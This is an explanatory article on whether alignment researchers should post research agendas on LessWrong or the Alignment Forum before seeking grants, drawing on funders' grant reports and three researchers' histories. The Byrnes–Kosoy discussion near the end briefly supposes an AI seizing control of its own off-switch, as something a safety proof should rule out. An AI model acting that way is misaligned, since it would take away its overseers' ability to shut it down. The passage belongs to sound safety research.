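# Posting a research agenda on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum before seeking alignment grants

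## What is the advice, and what is the reasoning behind it?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values and intentions. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, non-profits or universities, while independent researchers choose their own problems and usually live on grants. People who want to become independent researchers are often advised to post their research plan on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two public websites where alignment researchers publish and argue, before applying for grants.

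A research agenda is a written plan that explains which problems a researcher will work on and why, what methods they will use, and what success would look like. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page defines the term more loosely, to include work the writer would like other people to do. It also says that agendas make research "more legible", a term that comes up often in this discussion. A plan is legible when a reviewer who does not know the applicant can judge both the plan and the skills behind it.

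### The two sites

LessWrong is older and more open than the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in 2009 as a forum about how to reason well, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone can open an account and submit a post. According to LessWrong's *New User's Guide*, moderators read every first post and first comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. LessWrong's policy on AI-written text also bars first-time writers from using any AI output in their submissions.

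The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. The LessWrong team runs it on the same database as LessWrong, and the two sites differ mainly in who may post. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review. Working on alignment professionally does not guarantee membership. An administrator replying under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* explained that the team sends invitations in rounds and treats applications only as input when deciding whom to invite.

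Outsiders can get a post onto the Alignment Forum in two ways. They can submit it there directly, and the staff will decide within three days and give at least a one-sentence reason if they refuse. The post also appears on LessWrong, whatever the staff decide. Alternatively, they can post on LessWrong and hope that a Forum member or administrator promotes the post. Either way, a newcomer's first readers will be on LessWrong, so the choice of site matters less than it seems.

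### Why explain so much?

The fullest statement of the advice is John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, posted on LessWrong in November 2021. Wentworth, a former data scientist, was by then an independent researcher with several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has since announced its closure. He wrote for people who wanted to set their own direction and already had the technical skills, which he put at roughly graduate level, with or without the degree. He warned that his remarks on getting paid were speculative and that nobody at the LTFF had endorsed them.

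Wentworth begins his argument by calling the field preparadigmatic, meaning that the people in it do not yet share a framework, methods or a standard of good work. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Wentworth quotes Kuhn's account of optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and could choose experiments fairly freely, because there was no agreed list of phenomena that a theory had to explain.

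Wentworth thinks this makes alignment a good field for independent researchers, since it needs new ways of framing the problem and they have no commitment to the existing ones. But it also makes them hard to assess. In a mature science, a reviewer can compare a proposal with known problems and accepted methods, so the applicant can leave most of the justification unsaid. Alignment reviewers can't do this, and two competent reviewers may disagree about what the problem is. Wentworth never quite spells out this contrast, though the rest of the argument depends on it. Alignment applicants have to explain why their problems matter, why their tools look promising, what results to expect and where the work is meant to lead. Wentworth says the field needs these explanations to arrive at a paradigm, and researchers need them to get paid.

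Wentworth also wants the explanation to describe the process that actually led the applicant to the idea, including informal hunches, rather than the best case they can assemble for it afterwards. He draws on the LessWrong essay "The Bottom Line". "The Bottom Line" argues that once someone has settled on a conclusion, nothing they write in its defence makes it any more correct, because only what led them to settle on it counts. Wentworth says that his undergraduate teachers taught him to make up claims about how research would help the world, and he expects the LTFF to look very unkindly on applicants who do the same.

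This is a good reason to prefer an honest history of an idea to a sales pitch, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers can tell the two apart, since a clever applicant can construct a plausible history as easily as a plausible justification. Publishing probably helps a little, because a writer who has to answer objections in the comments shows more of their thinking than they would in a finished document.

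### The Hamming questions

Wentworth suggests that applicants check whether they have a strategy by answering two questions: what are the most important problems in alignment, and how are you going to solve them? The exercise comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who used to sit with the chemists at lunch and ask them what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he would ask which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important.

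He thought the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field was having no clear idea of what the main bottlenecks are or how their own work would ease them. Decent answers to those two questions, clearly explained, would probably keep an application out of what he called the "giant pile" from people without them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could give such answers got a grant, though the answers did not quite guarantee one. He did not think they were necessary either, and pointed to Steven Byrnes, another independent researcher, who had found a way in without setting out to make a major contribution.

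That guess about a large majority is not based on a count, and it reflects conditions at the time. Wentworth wrote that the fund was then complaining of too few good projects to spend its money on. A funder in that position can fund every plan that meets its standard. When money is short, it has to rank those plans, and a clear answer to Hamming's questions will help an applicant less. The agenda did not have to match the reviewer's own opinions, though. Wentworth advised applicants to assume that grantmakers cared more about a plausible path to usefulness than about which side someone took in the field's ongoing arguments.

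### Three routes to a grant

Having a strategy is one thing and getting a stranger to see it is another. On the second, Wentworth passes on what he calls a rough model from Oliver Habryka, then one of the LTFF's fund managers, the people who evaluate applications and vote on grants. In this model, someone who gets a grant for alignment research has usually done one of three things:

- written an application which itself makes clear that they understand the alignment problem and have a real strategy;
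- obtained a reference from someone the fund managers know and trust;
- put material online that shows the same understanding and strategy, with LessWrong posts and comments as the central example.

Habryka also led the team behind LessWrong, so he was unusually likely to have read an applicant's posts and to approve of writing them. Reviewers at other funders may be less likely to do either.

Wentworth expected the third route to be the main one for newcomers, largely because the other two are hard for them. He describes the stand-alone application as rare and difficult. People write it as if for an academic funding body, when Habryka wished they would write as if emailing him about their plans, and clear communication is hard even for someone who understands the problem. A reference requires knowing the right people. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), Alex Altair,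 an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a small research team, says that someone he already knows is far less work than an unknown applicant, who is "literally a random person from the internet" and whom he has to vet from scratch.

Posting can also open up the other routes. A person who writes and comments a lot will eventually get to know people who could vouch for them, though Wentworth concedes this takes quite a bit of time, especially for anyone outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Writers also learn from readers' reactions which explanations people understand. Once the thinking is written up, applying takes little work; Wentworth's applications took about a day each.

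### What the post should contain

Wentworth's most repeated instruction for the post itself is to give examples. He says they should come at the start, before the general explanation, because even readers with a strong technical background often skip dense mathematics. He also asks theorists to sketch possible experiments and experimenters to sketch the theory behind theirs. On finding an idea worth posting, he quotes Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who remarked that most people who set off in a direction "no one else has tried" end up in the obvious one that everybody else has tried. To avoid this, Wentworth suggests using knowledge that others in the field lack, which in his own case included systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

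Wentworth had published a document of roughly this kind himself in April 2021. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out a project to test the conjecture that in most physical systems nearly all the detail makes no difference far away, that the little that matters fits into a short summary, and that these summaries are the everyday concepts people use. If so, many different minds, human or artificial, should learn roughly the same concepts.

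One of his examples is a box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. A full description takes six numbers per ball, three for position and three for velocity. Chaos magnifies any small uncertainty in those numbers until nothing about the starting arrangement remains predictable, apart from what stays fixed: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Those few quantities are the summary, and they are also what the ideal gas law deals in. More formally, let X and Y be the detailed states of two distant systems, and S(X) and S(Y) their summaries. The claim is that

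P(X | Y, S(X), S(Y)) = P(X | S(X), S(Y)),

so that anyone who already has both summaries learns nothing more about one system from the details of the other.

The table sets the parts that Wentworth asks for beside what his own post supplies.

| What a post should contain | What the 2021 project introduction supplies |
|---|---|
| The key problems, and why they are central | People care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum states. Nobody knows how to define such things in physical terms, or how to translate between human concepts and a machine's. |
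| The intuitions and models behind the strategy | Summaries of four earlier posts, with a resistor, the bouncing balls, a gear and a sled as examples. |
| Conjectures and tools | Three separate claims: short summaries exist for most physical systems; they match human concepts; many kinds of mind learn them. |
| Possible tests | An experiment for each claim. The first two simulate a realistic system in detail, then check whether what matters at a distance is a short summary and whether people recognise it. The third trains an AI model in a world with known abstractions and looks for them inside it. |
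| A vision of success | An "abstraction thermometer": a tool that finds the abstractions in any environment and presents them in a standard form. |
| Expected applications | A way to specify human concepts, and so the things people value, precisely enough for an AI system. |
| Examples before generalities | Missing. The post opens with the abstract definition. |

Wentworth also described the planned order of work in the post. The first task was to find practical algorithms for calculating the summaries, because brute force would mean evaluating integrals over an enormous number of variables. The next was to find a way to check whether a trained system had learned a given abstraction. After that he hoped to alternate between experiments and theorems, though he admitted that he was not sure what the theorems should state.

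A LessWrong reviewer found the project worthy but Wentworth's post hard for beginners, and asked what would count as success or failure. The thermometer is a clear picture of success, but Wentworth gives no result that would make him abandon the hypothesis, and an applicant who copies the format would do well to add one. The post was still clear enough to argue with. Two years later, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Jenner, Lang and Chan, restated the agenda's main claims, gave formal proofs of several of its results and criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

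As evidence that publishing wins grants, though, the example is worth nothing. Its last lines record that the LTFF had already funded the project.

### Who else gives this advice

Versions of this advice have circulated for years. The AI Alignment Forum tells beginners to read some introductory material and then write up their thoughts on LessWrong for feedback. MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, linked to Wentworth's post in its calls for applicants in September 2024 and March 2025. *Survey results* (2025), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations look for in recruits. The leaders strongly emphasised working in public, through blog posts, comments and projects, because employers need some way of knowing that a person can do the work. Wentworth makes the same point about legibility, but these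 leaders were talking about hiring, and about public work of any kind more than about agendas.

None of these sources measured whether applicants who publish do better than those who don't. One LessWrong reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the advice was about right, but wanted to hear from grantmakers or from someone who had got started by following it.

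## How have grantmakers used forum posts?

The best evidence comes from the LTFF, which for several years published its reasons for individual grants. The fund manager who most wanted to make a grant usually wrote the explanation, so the reports show what persuaded a supporter. In several of them, the manager explains which posts they had read and what they concluded from them. The reports leave out rejected applicants, so readers can't tell from them how much posting improved a person's chances.

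### Posts as a track record

Wentworth is the clearest case. The fund first supported him in November 2019, with $30,000. Habryka (2019) wrote that Wentworth had been posting his ideas very actively on the Alignment Forum, where several top researchers had engaged with them and commented favourably. Habryka called this "one of the main reasons for this grant". Habryka also had strong references for Wentworth, who had recently proposed research directions at a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. Habryka was relying on the replies as well as the posts. A comment thread in which experts take an idea seriously partly serves as a reference, and a fund manager can read it in a few minutes.

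The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report explains more fully a later award of $35,000 for the natural abstraction project. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest fund manager, considered his own assessment of the ideas, Wentworth's record, and the opinions of people Hubinger trusted.

Hubinger found the work very exciting on the inside view. It built on "Alignment By Default", his favourite of Wentworth's posts, which argues that an AI model that learns human concepts in training might turn out aligned without much special effort. He did not expect the project to change his mind much about how likely that was, but he thought the question mattered for strategy.

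He wrote that he would have backed Wentworth anyway because "Alignment By Default" and many other posts were good. He thought researchers who have shown they can do good work should get "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that excite them but not other people. He added that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also of MIRI, shared his high opinion of Wentworth. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one didn't score it.

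The only post Hubinger named is an argument about how AI might turn out, not a research plan. Hubinger was rewarding research that Wentworth had already published, and a newcomer who has posted only an agenda has much less to show.

Adam Gleave, another fund manager, used posts in a similar way when he assessed Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 in the same round to move from theoretical computer science into alignment. Shimi had a doctorate in distributed computing, but Gleave didn't know that area well enough to judge Shimi's papers, which had only six citations between them. He relied mainly on Shimi's newer writing about AI and particularly liked a literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave took the review as evidence that Shimi understood the existing work and was ready to attempt a formal definition.

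Gleave still wanted more than posts. He sets a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thinks it is hard to be productive in isolation. He was reassured that Shimi had research experience and received about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger.

### Backing people whose projects the reviewer doubted

Alexander Turner's case shows most clearly how a fund manager could value someone's posts while doubting their agenda, although he was a doctoral student when he applied and so not strictly an independent researcher. Turner worked on impact measures, which are rules meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. In his application, he described the aim as getting a machine that would otherwise make as many paperclips as possible to stop at a few thousand.

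Habryka recommended $30,000 for Turner in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, mostly because of how Turner had taught himself the subject. Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asked readers early on what he should study. He began working on open problems long before he had covered all the usual background. He also wrote up his hypotheses clearly, sought early feedback on them and soon made original contributions.

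Habryka thought impact measures, Turner's research direction, were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and he asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process alone. Turner's public record made Habryka want to fund him, but Habryka wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, if other researchers he trusted had not been enthusiastic about impact measures.

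By September 2020, when the fund gave Turner another $30,000, Habryka was still sceptical of the agenda but "substantially more open" to the idea that the approach would yield something interesting. He also praised the effort Turner had put into explaining his ideas in "Reframing Impact", a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. Habryka wrote that researchers often publish clumsy formulations and leave others to struggle with them, which harms the field later. When the fund renewed its support again in 2021, Habryka did little new investigation because he had been following Turner's work closely for two years.

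David Manheim's public writing mattered even more. A policy researcher, he wanted to spend two or three months modelling how governments and companies might act as AI became more powerful. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report records a $30,000 award, although Habryka distrusted much academic work on international relations and was not excited about the project.

Habryka trusted Manheim's judgement instead, partly because Manheim had worked with respected biosecurity teams and co-written a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. But Habryka put particular weight on Manheim's habit of sharing his thinking openly online, where others could engage with it. Without that record, Habryka probably would not have recommended the grant, and he would have been fairly hesitant to recommend another if Manheim had stopped.

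In the same explanation, Habryka complained that people in biosecurity often kept their reasoning secret for safety reasons, so he couldn't tell whether their conclusions were sound. He worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt one another's beliefs without hearing the arguments for them. A researcher who argues in public gives a funder some reasoning to check, which is useful even when the funder disagrees with the conclusion.

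In 2021 the fund gave $80,000 to a larger group that Manheim led with Daniel Eth, a researcher and guest fund manager who took no part in the decision. Habryka thought the plan was "quite high-level and vague" but supported it, partly because Manheim intended to keep publishing his findings and thoughts.

### Grants to people who had posted little

The Long-Term Future Fund also supported people with no such record. Marc-Everin Carauleanu received $2,491 in 2021 to write a paper or blog post on how altruism evolved in humans and what that might teach alignment researchers. The fund said he was "pretty unknown to all of us" and seemed to have done little previous AI safety research. Hubinger liked the idea because evolution is the only known case of a simple optimising process producing a human-level one, and thought the choice of topic showed good research taste.

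Hubinger then talked to Carauleanu. Hubinger also had some experience with Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, who would be working with Carauleanu, and thought both were smart and worth a chance. The small sum lowered the bar a little, though Hubinger said this was not a very large factor. A good idea in the application, a conversation and a known collaborator together served the purpose that posts had served for Wentworth. The same combination might not have won someone a full year's salary.

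Larger grants went to people known mainly through private contact. Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting, received $30,000 and $40,000 in 2019 and $80,401 in 2021. Habryka supported the first grant and noted that she had been part of the existential risk network for several years. By the third, the fund could judge the research it had already paid for. Eth, who wrote the 2021 explanation, urged her to post more unfinished work, because she would get more feedback and many people who would value her research didn't know it existed. He recommended posting as a way to do better research, and the fund had already supported her twice without it.

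Personal acquaintance played an even larger part in some of the 2019 grants. In April, Alex Zhu, then a fund manager, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. He wrote that each had promising research directions and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the results. Zhu disclosed in the reports that he had founded a company with one of the three, and that a researcher he recommended that August had been his friend since university.

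### Did the fund favour LessWrong users?

In 2019, a commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, wrote that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund had supported in its April and August rounds seemed to have little or no online presence. Turner and Manheim were the only exceptions the commenter knew of. The commenter would have preferred to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five examples, including Wentworth, Byrnes and Hubinger. The commenter suggested that such people might not be applying, or that the fund managers might be easier to impress in person.

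Habryka replied that the main reason was a shortage of applications. He was most excited about people who took part in alignment discussions online, but relatively few of them had applied, and some of the grants had come about through Zhu's networking. He also thought that he and the commenter might disagree about which online contributions were a sign of competence. An applicant with a long posting history can therefore fail to impress a reviewer who has read it.

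One of the five people on the commenter's list offered another explanation. People who post a lot may do so because they are isolated and have few colleagues to give them feedback. They may also have nobody to provide a reference, for the same reason. He didn't think the effect was large, but if his explanation is right, posting is most useful to the people with the fewest alternatives, which fits Wentworth's advice to newcomers.

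Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, said that most researchers in the field posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and that anyone who followed only LessWrong would get a distorted picture of the field. He also expected Habryka to be strongly biased towards people who liked to interact with LessWrong over others whose research was equally good.

As the head of LessWrong, Habryka was not a neutral reader, and he wrote his 2019 grant explanations with Ben Pace, who worked with him on both forums. He confirmed in a reply that he preferred active posters. But this preference can't explain most of the grants in those two rounds, since so many went to people who hardly posted. The reports contain better evidence that knowing a fund manager personally helped.

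Gleave's treatment of Shimi also shows that he, like Habryka, took posts seriously. Hubinger is a weaker example, because he was one of the active posters on the commenter's list. All of them already knew the forums and the people who wrote there. A reviewer who doesn't know them may see a LessWrong post as an ordinary blog post and not know which commenters are experts.

### Who reads such posts now?

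The LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Caleb Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explained that he and the other managers had competing work and that many more funders had entered the field. He also found that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, created legal complications for the charity that housed the fund.

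According to Parikh, the LTFF relied largely on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, and only a minority of it on grants. This may explain why its managers used forum posts so readily, since researchers like Hubinger had often read an applicant's posts for their own purposes before any application arrived. Full-time grantmakers may not know the posts exist unless someone tells them.

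The LTFF's direct replacement has a full-time team. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lowe Lundin, 2026) describes a fund for early-stage projects that accepts applications at any time, including from individuals, and typically makes grants below $150,000. Lundin hopes to find projects that nobody would have thought to request, and he doesn't list public writing as a requirement for applicants.

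The Transformative AI Fund has promised regular reports explaining a selection of its grants, the first before the end of 2026. Those will be a better guide to how it makes grants than anything the LTFF did. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to give, relied on the LTFF in its recommendations, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* page doesn't extend that judgement to the new fund. The organisation expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027, once there is a record to review.

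Up to three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started in 2026 and describes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators investigate projects and rank them by how much good they think the next dollar would do. Funders decide which evaluators to trust and with how much money, or rank projects themselves. If two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

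Suppose two funders on Lightcone Commons have $3 million and $1 million to give away. The first wants to give a project up to $100,000, and the second wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, paying $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder covers the last $50,000 alone. Nobody can veto the grant, whereas any manager at the LTFF in 2019 could block a recommendation. An applicant on Lightcone Commons may therefore need to convince only one evaluator with enough money behind them.

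Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due by about 23 October 2026. The application has four required sections, on the work, the use of the money, the people involved and practical details, and none includes a request for public writing. But evaluators can recommend people who never applied. The first evaluators included Habryka, Parikh, LessWrong founder Yudkowsky and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher and blogger. The LTFF gave Van Nostrand $19,000 in 2019, partly because of her long record of writing online. Evaluators like these are likely to come across a good LessWrong post, or at least to know how to judge one.

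A reader of Parikh's announcement raised the old worry about favouritism, pointing out that in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people making the decisions.

Some LTFF managers also planned to continue at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which was to contribute about $2 million to the first Lightcone round. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* page mentions a "track record of previous valuable work" as a factor in its decisions, along with a clear account of how a project would reduce AI risk. An agenda can provide that account, but an applicant needs finished work to show a track record, whether or not that work appeared on a forum.

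The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project runs a more formal competition, with full proposals and expert review. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Writing for LessWrong may help an applicant find the weak points in a plan, but the proposal itself has to explain the plan, because a reviewer may never see the post.

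## What happened to researchers who published first?

John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Steven Byrnes all posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum before receiving grants for their research. All three have described how they got the funding, and the funders' records cover many of the same events. Most of their earlier posts were about particular ideas. Only Kosoy is known to have published a full agenda before getting money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and she had already been posting research by then.

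### John Wentworth

Wentworth left his data science job in late 2018. He had never been to graduate school, but he had already written a fair amount on LessWrong and worked on some problems about agency, or what makes something an agent with goals. According to *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he spent the next year trying a few things before he settled on alignment. He guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to work on alignment could enter the field in a few months.

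In November 2019 he received his first grant, the $30,000 from the LTFF that Habryka recommended partly because of his forum posts. It funded work on a theory of abstraction for "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

The grant supported *Abstraction 2020*, a series of 26 posts. Hubinger could therefore read work the fund had already paid for when he assessed Wentworth's next application, for the $35,000 project on natural abstractions. Wentworth published his introduction to that project, the closest thing to a research agenda in this history, after he received the money.

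Later that year, Wentworth no longer needed a specific project to get a grant. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) list $50,000 for him to do six months of "general research". Hubinger wrote that Wentworth was experienced enough for open-ended work. The fund referred this grant to a private donor because such work might go beyond what a charity could pay for.

In the same round, the fund gave $45,000 to Aysajan Eziz for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth, who had received his own first grant two years earlier. Habryka had little information about Eziz but was excited about more people working with Wentworth.

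### The criticism of Wentworth's mathematics

The most detailed criticism of Wentworth's work came from Nate Soares of MIRI in 2023, well after these grants. Soares was sympathetic. He had hoped for something like natural abstractions himself and wanted to know whether Wentworth had got further. He questioned Wentworth during about 36 hours of travel together across the United States, and they continued the discussion online.

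One of Soares's objections was to Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market will sometimes turn down a guaranteed gain. In Soares's example, Alice refuses a deal in which she loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Bob then refuses the same deal with the roles reversed. Each would have gained $2 if they had accepted both deals. Soares replied that two capable people would do that, or agree in advance to share the proceeds. Wentworth seemed to change his mind after seeing this example, though more abstract versions of the objection had not gotten the point across.

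Soares's main complaint was about a theorem meant to support natural abstractions. It starts with an infinite collection of random variables, X. Pick one variable at random, redraw its value given all the others, and keep repeating this. Let F(X) stand for everything about the collection that the process never changes. Let f(X) be any other finite piece of information about the collection, and let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be any sequence of different variables from it. Wentworth claimed that

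MI( f(X) ; Xₖ, Xₖ₊₁, … | F(X) ) → 0 as k → ∞,

where MI, or mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, anyone who knows F(X) learns almost nothing more about the far end of the sequence from other facts about the collection. F(X) would then be the natural summary.

Soares didn't particularly doubt that the theorem was true, but he could not derive anything from it about a finite system. He found a case where the answer for infinitely many variables differed from the value that finite collections approached as they grew. People's concepts describe finite things. His example was windows, of which the world contains only finitely many. He thought this flaw was fatal to the theorem as it stood but expected that someone could repair it.

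Soares also questioned Wentworth's use of a generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a result about when a short summary can capture everything that data reveals about an unknown quantity. Wentworth took it to show that if only a little information connects distant parts of a system, a short summary of any local observation will capture what that observation reveals about the system. Soares pointed out that the theorem assumes such a summary exists, which was what he wanted explained. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked him.

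Soares concluded that the mathematics Wentworth presented as support for his claims was often only suggestive, but on balance he was still enthusiastic about the research direction. He thought the critique by Jenner, Lang and Chan was more thorough than his own and more exact about the weak points in the mathematics.

The grants may still have been good bets, since Hubinger was backing a productive researcher with an interesting question. But the episode shows that a good reception for a series of posts doesn't guarantee that its technical results are sound. Soares needed far longer to find these problems than a fund manager is likely to spend on a $35,000 application.

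### Vanessa Kosoy

Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked in software for many years, mostly in computer vision. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that she began alignment research in her free time and posted her ideas on LessWrong. Invitations to workshops followed, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her, which let her spend less time on other work. Support from the LTFF later allowed her to do research full time.

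Her learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents. By an agent she means a system that has goals, learns detailed models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants the theory to cover humans too, since it might then help explain how an AI could learn human values. The tools come largely from learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn and how much data and computation it needs. A central idea is regret. If V* is the best score that any algorithm could expect on some objective, and V(A) is the score that algorithm A can expect, then

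regret(A) = V* − V(A).

A regret bound is a proof that this gap will stay below a certain size. On its own it guarantees only good performance, but it also guarantees safety if the researcher has chosen an objective that an algorithm can't score well on by behaving dangerously.

Existing proofs of this kind usually assume that the learner can recover from any mistake, but a powerful AI might make one that nobody can undo. In one of Kosoy's proposals, the AI hands decisions to a human and takes over only when it is fairly confident that the human could have chosen the same action. The proof requires that the human never makes an irreversible mistake and sometimes makes the best choice.

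Many proofs also assume that the learner's starting hypotheses include a true description of the world. This is impossible for a computer that is itself part of that world. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about an endless string of ones and zeros might be that every odd-numbered digit is zero, with nothing specified about the even-numbered ones. Mathematically, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

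### The 2018 prize

Kosoy set out this agenda in a 2018 essay, which won $7,500 in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize. The researcher Paul Christiano paid for the prize, a competition for new public writing on alignment. Twelve people entered that round. The judges, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. They most valued its explanation of why Kosoy was working on these problems, which was concrete enough "to encourage productive debate and disagreement". Wentworth later advised applicants to do much the same. Alexander Turner won the second prize of $2,500 for two posts on impact measures, less than a year before his first LTFF grant.

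Kosoy later commented that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay, or would have written it much later. She usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems, partly as a matter of personal motivation. She thought writing the essay had been the right decision whether or not it won.

Some critics of the prize thought it mostly rewarded established researchers for work they would have done anyway, and one suggested that the polished winning entries had discouraged beginners. But the prize seems to have prompted at least one piece of work, Kosoy's essay. Turner had developed his ideas in his spare time while doing coursework and unrelated research on molecule design.

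### How much did Kosoy's essay help?

Kosoy's first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund came more than two years after the essay. The fund's *November 2020* grant report records $100,000 for work "based on the Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda", so the essay gave the fund a defined programme to support. But Habryka, who recommended the grant, wrote that he had not had the chance to understand the agenda fully.

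Habryka relied mainly on references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and several independent researchers. Almost all of them thought Kosoy's approach was worth pursuing, though they didn't all consider it the most promising one. He could judge some of her other writing himself, and praised her reviews of other people's articles and her comments on their research. He had also learned from her work on two narrower topics. This was the grant he was most excited about in that round.

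The essay may have helped indirectly by giving the referees a clear account of the agenda. Habryka himself, though, seems to have given more weight to Kosoy's criticism of other people's work. Applicants whose own research is hard to follow might also benefit from commenting on others' work, because a fund manager can assess a good comment on a familiar topic without first mastering a new theory.

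*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records another $100,000 for Kosoy. This paid half of her stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, which implies a full stipend of about $100,000 a year. Five years after the judges had praised the essay as accessible, one of Kosoy's main funders still couldn't assess the work it described. Habryka had still engaged relatively little with the central agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply, so he again relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions.

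Kosoy and Appel later worked together as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a public appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy reports that they spent about $400,000 in one year. The money came from ARIA (a British government research agency), a donor lottery, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MIRI and the LTFF, and the last two paid Kosoy directly. Despite her record, the appeal raised nothing and drew no comments, so it was no substitute for funders who already knew the work.

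Other researchers put serious effort into understanding Kosoy's work. After her first LTFF grant, Byrnes wrote a long introduction to her views for readers with little mathematics, warning at the top that his confidence was low. Kosoy answered his questions, and he included many of her replies next to the passages they corrected. When he wondered whether future AI systems would reason the way her theory describes, she explained that she wanted proofs about how well they would perform and was making no strong claim about how they would work inside.

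Byrnes still suspected that the approach obscured some of the hardest problems. A proof that an AI scores well on a safe objective implies that it won't seize control of its own off-switch, but he felt that this conclusion came too easily. Kosoy compared her method to cryptography, where a proof can rule out every attack without listing them, as long as its assumptions hold. She added that reaching such a proof takes a great deal of work and that some of the assumptions remain unproved. Wentworth hoped published agendas would attract this kind of engagement. In this case it took a patient reader and an author willing to correct his drafts, and it happened after the first LTFF grant.

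### Steven Byrnes

Byrnes describes how he started in a comment on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, when he had children and a full-time job as a physicist at Draper, a non-profit research laboratory. He had no strong qualifications in the field, and he first aimed to write helpful comments on other people's posts.

He first prepared an introductory talk on the subject, which he gave once but couldn't arrange to give again. He then started blogging about his own ideas. The first ones were no good, and he moved on to others, which he wrote about in his free time for about a year. Around June 2020 he started looking for funding to do the work full time, because he didn't want to move to another city to join an organisation.

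The LTFF turned him down but told him exactly what he would need before reapplying. He found the advice hard to follow in the little time he had, and he worked through it slowly. Meanwhile, somebody had forwarded the rejected application, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant.

Byrnes announced on LessWrong that his grant came from Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them chooses where the whole sum goes. The grant paid for a year of full-time work on how the human brain's algorithms might inform AI safety. He said the offer came "out of the blue". He gave only a short outline of the research plan in the announcement and invited readers to email him for the full proposal.

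Byrnes had a public record when he applied, but he hadn't posted his proposal even by the end. The record did not persuade the LTFF, and he doesn't say how much it influenced Barnes. The application evidently mattered, because it was the document people passed around. His posts may have made them more willing to forward it, but this isn't clear from his account.

Byrnes left Draper in 2021 and has worked on AI safety since March of that year, first on grants and later at Astera, a non-profit research organisation. He was still posting regularly on LessWrong in August 2026. In a comment on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects in public, he wrote that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He credits the discussions under his posts with much of his progress. He donates to the team that runs both sites and wrote the comment to support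 it, but he was well placed to know what had helped him.

### What can three successes show?

These histories make it plausible that public writing helps. It gave Wentworth readers who could vouch for him, brought Kosoy to MIRI's attention, and let Byrnes discover that his first ideas were bad before he sought funding for them. None of the three cases shows that publishing an agenda, rather than research or useful comments, wins a first grant.

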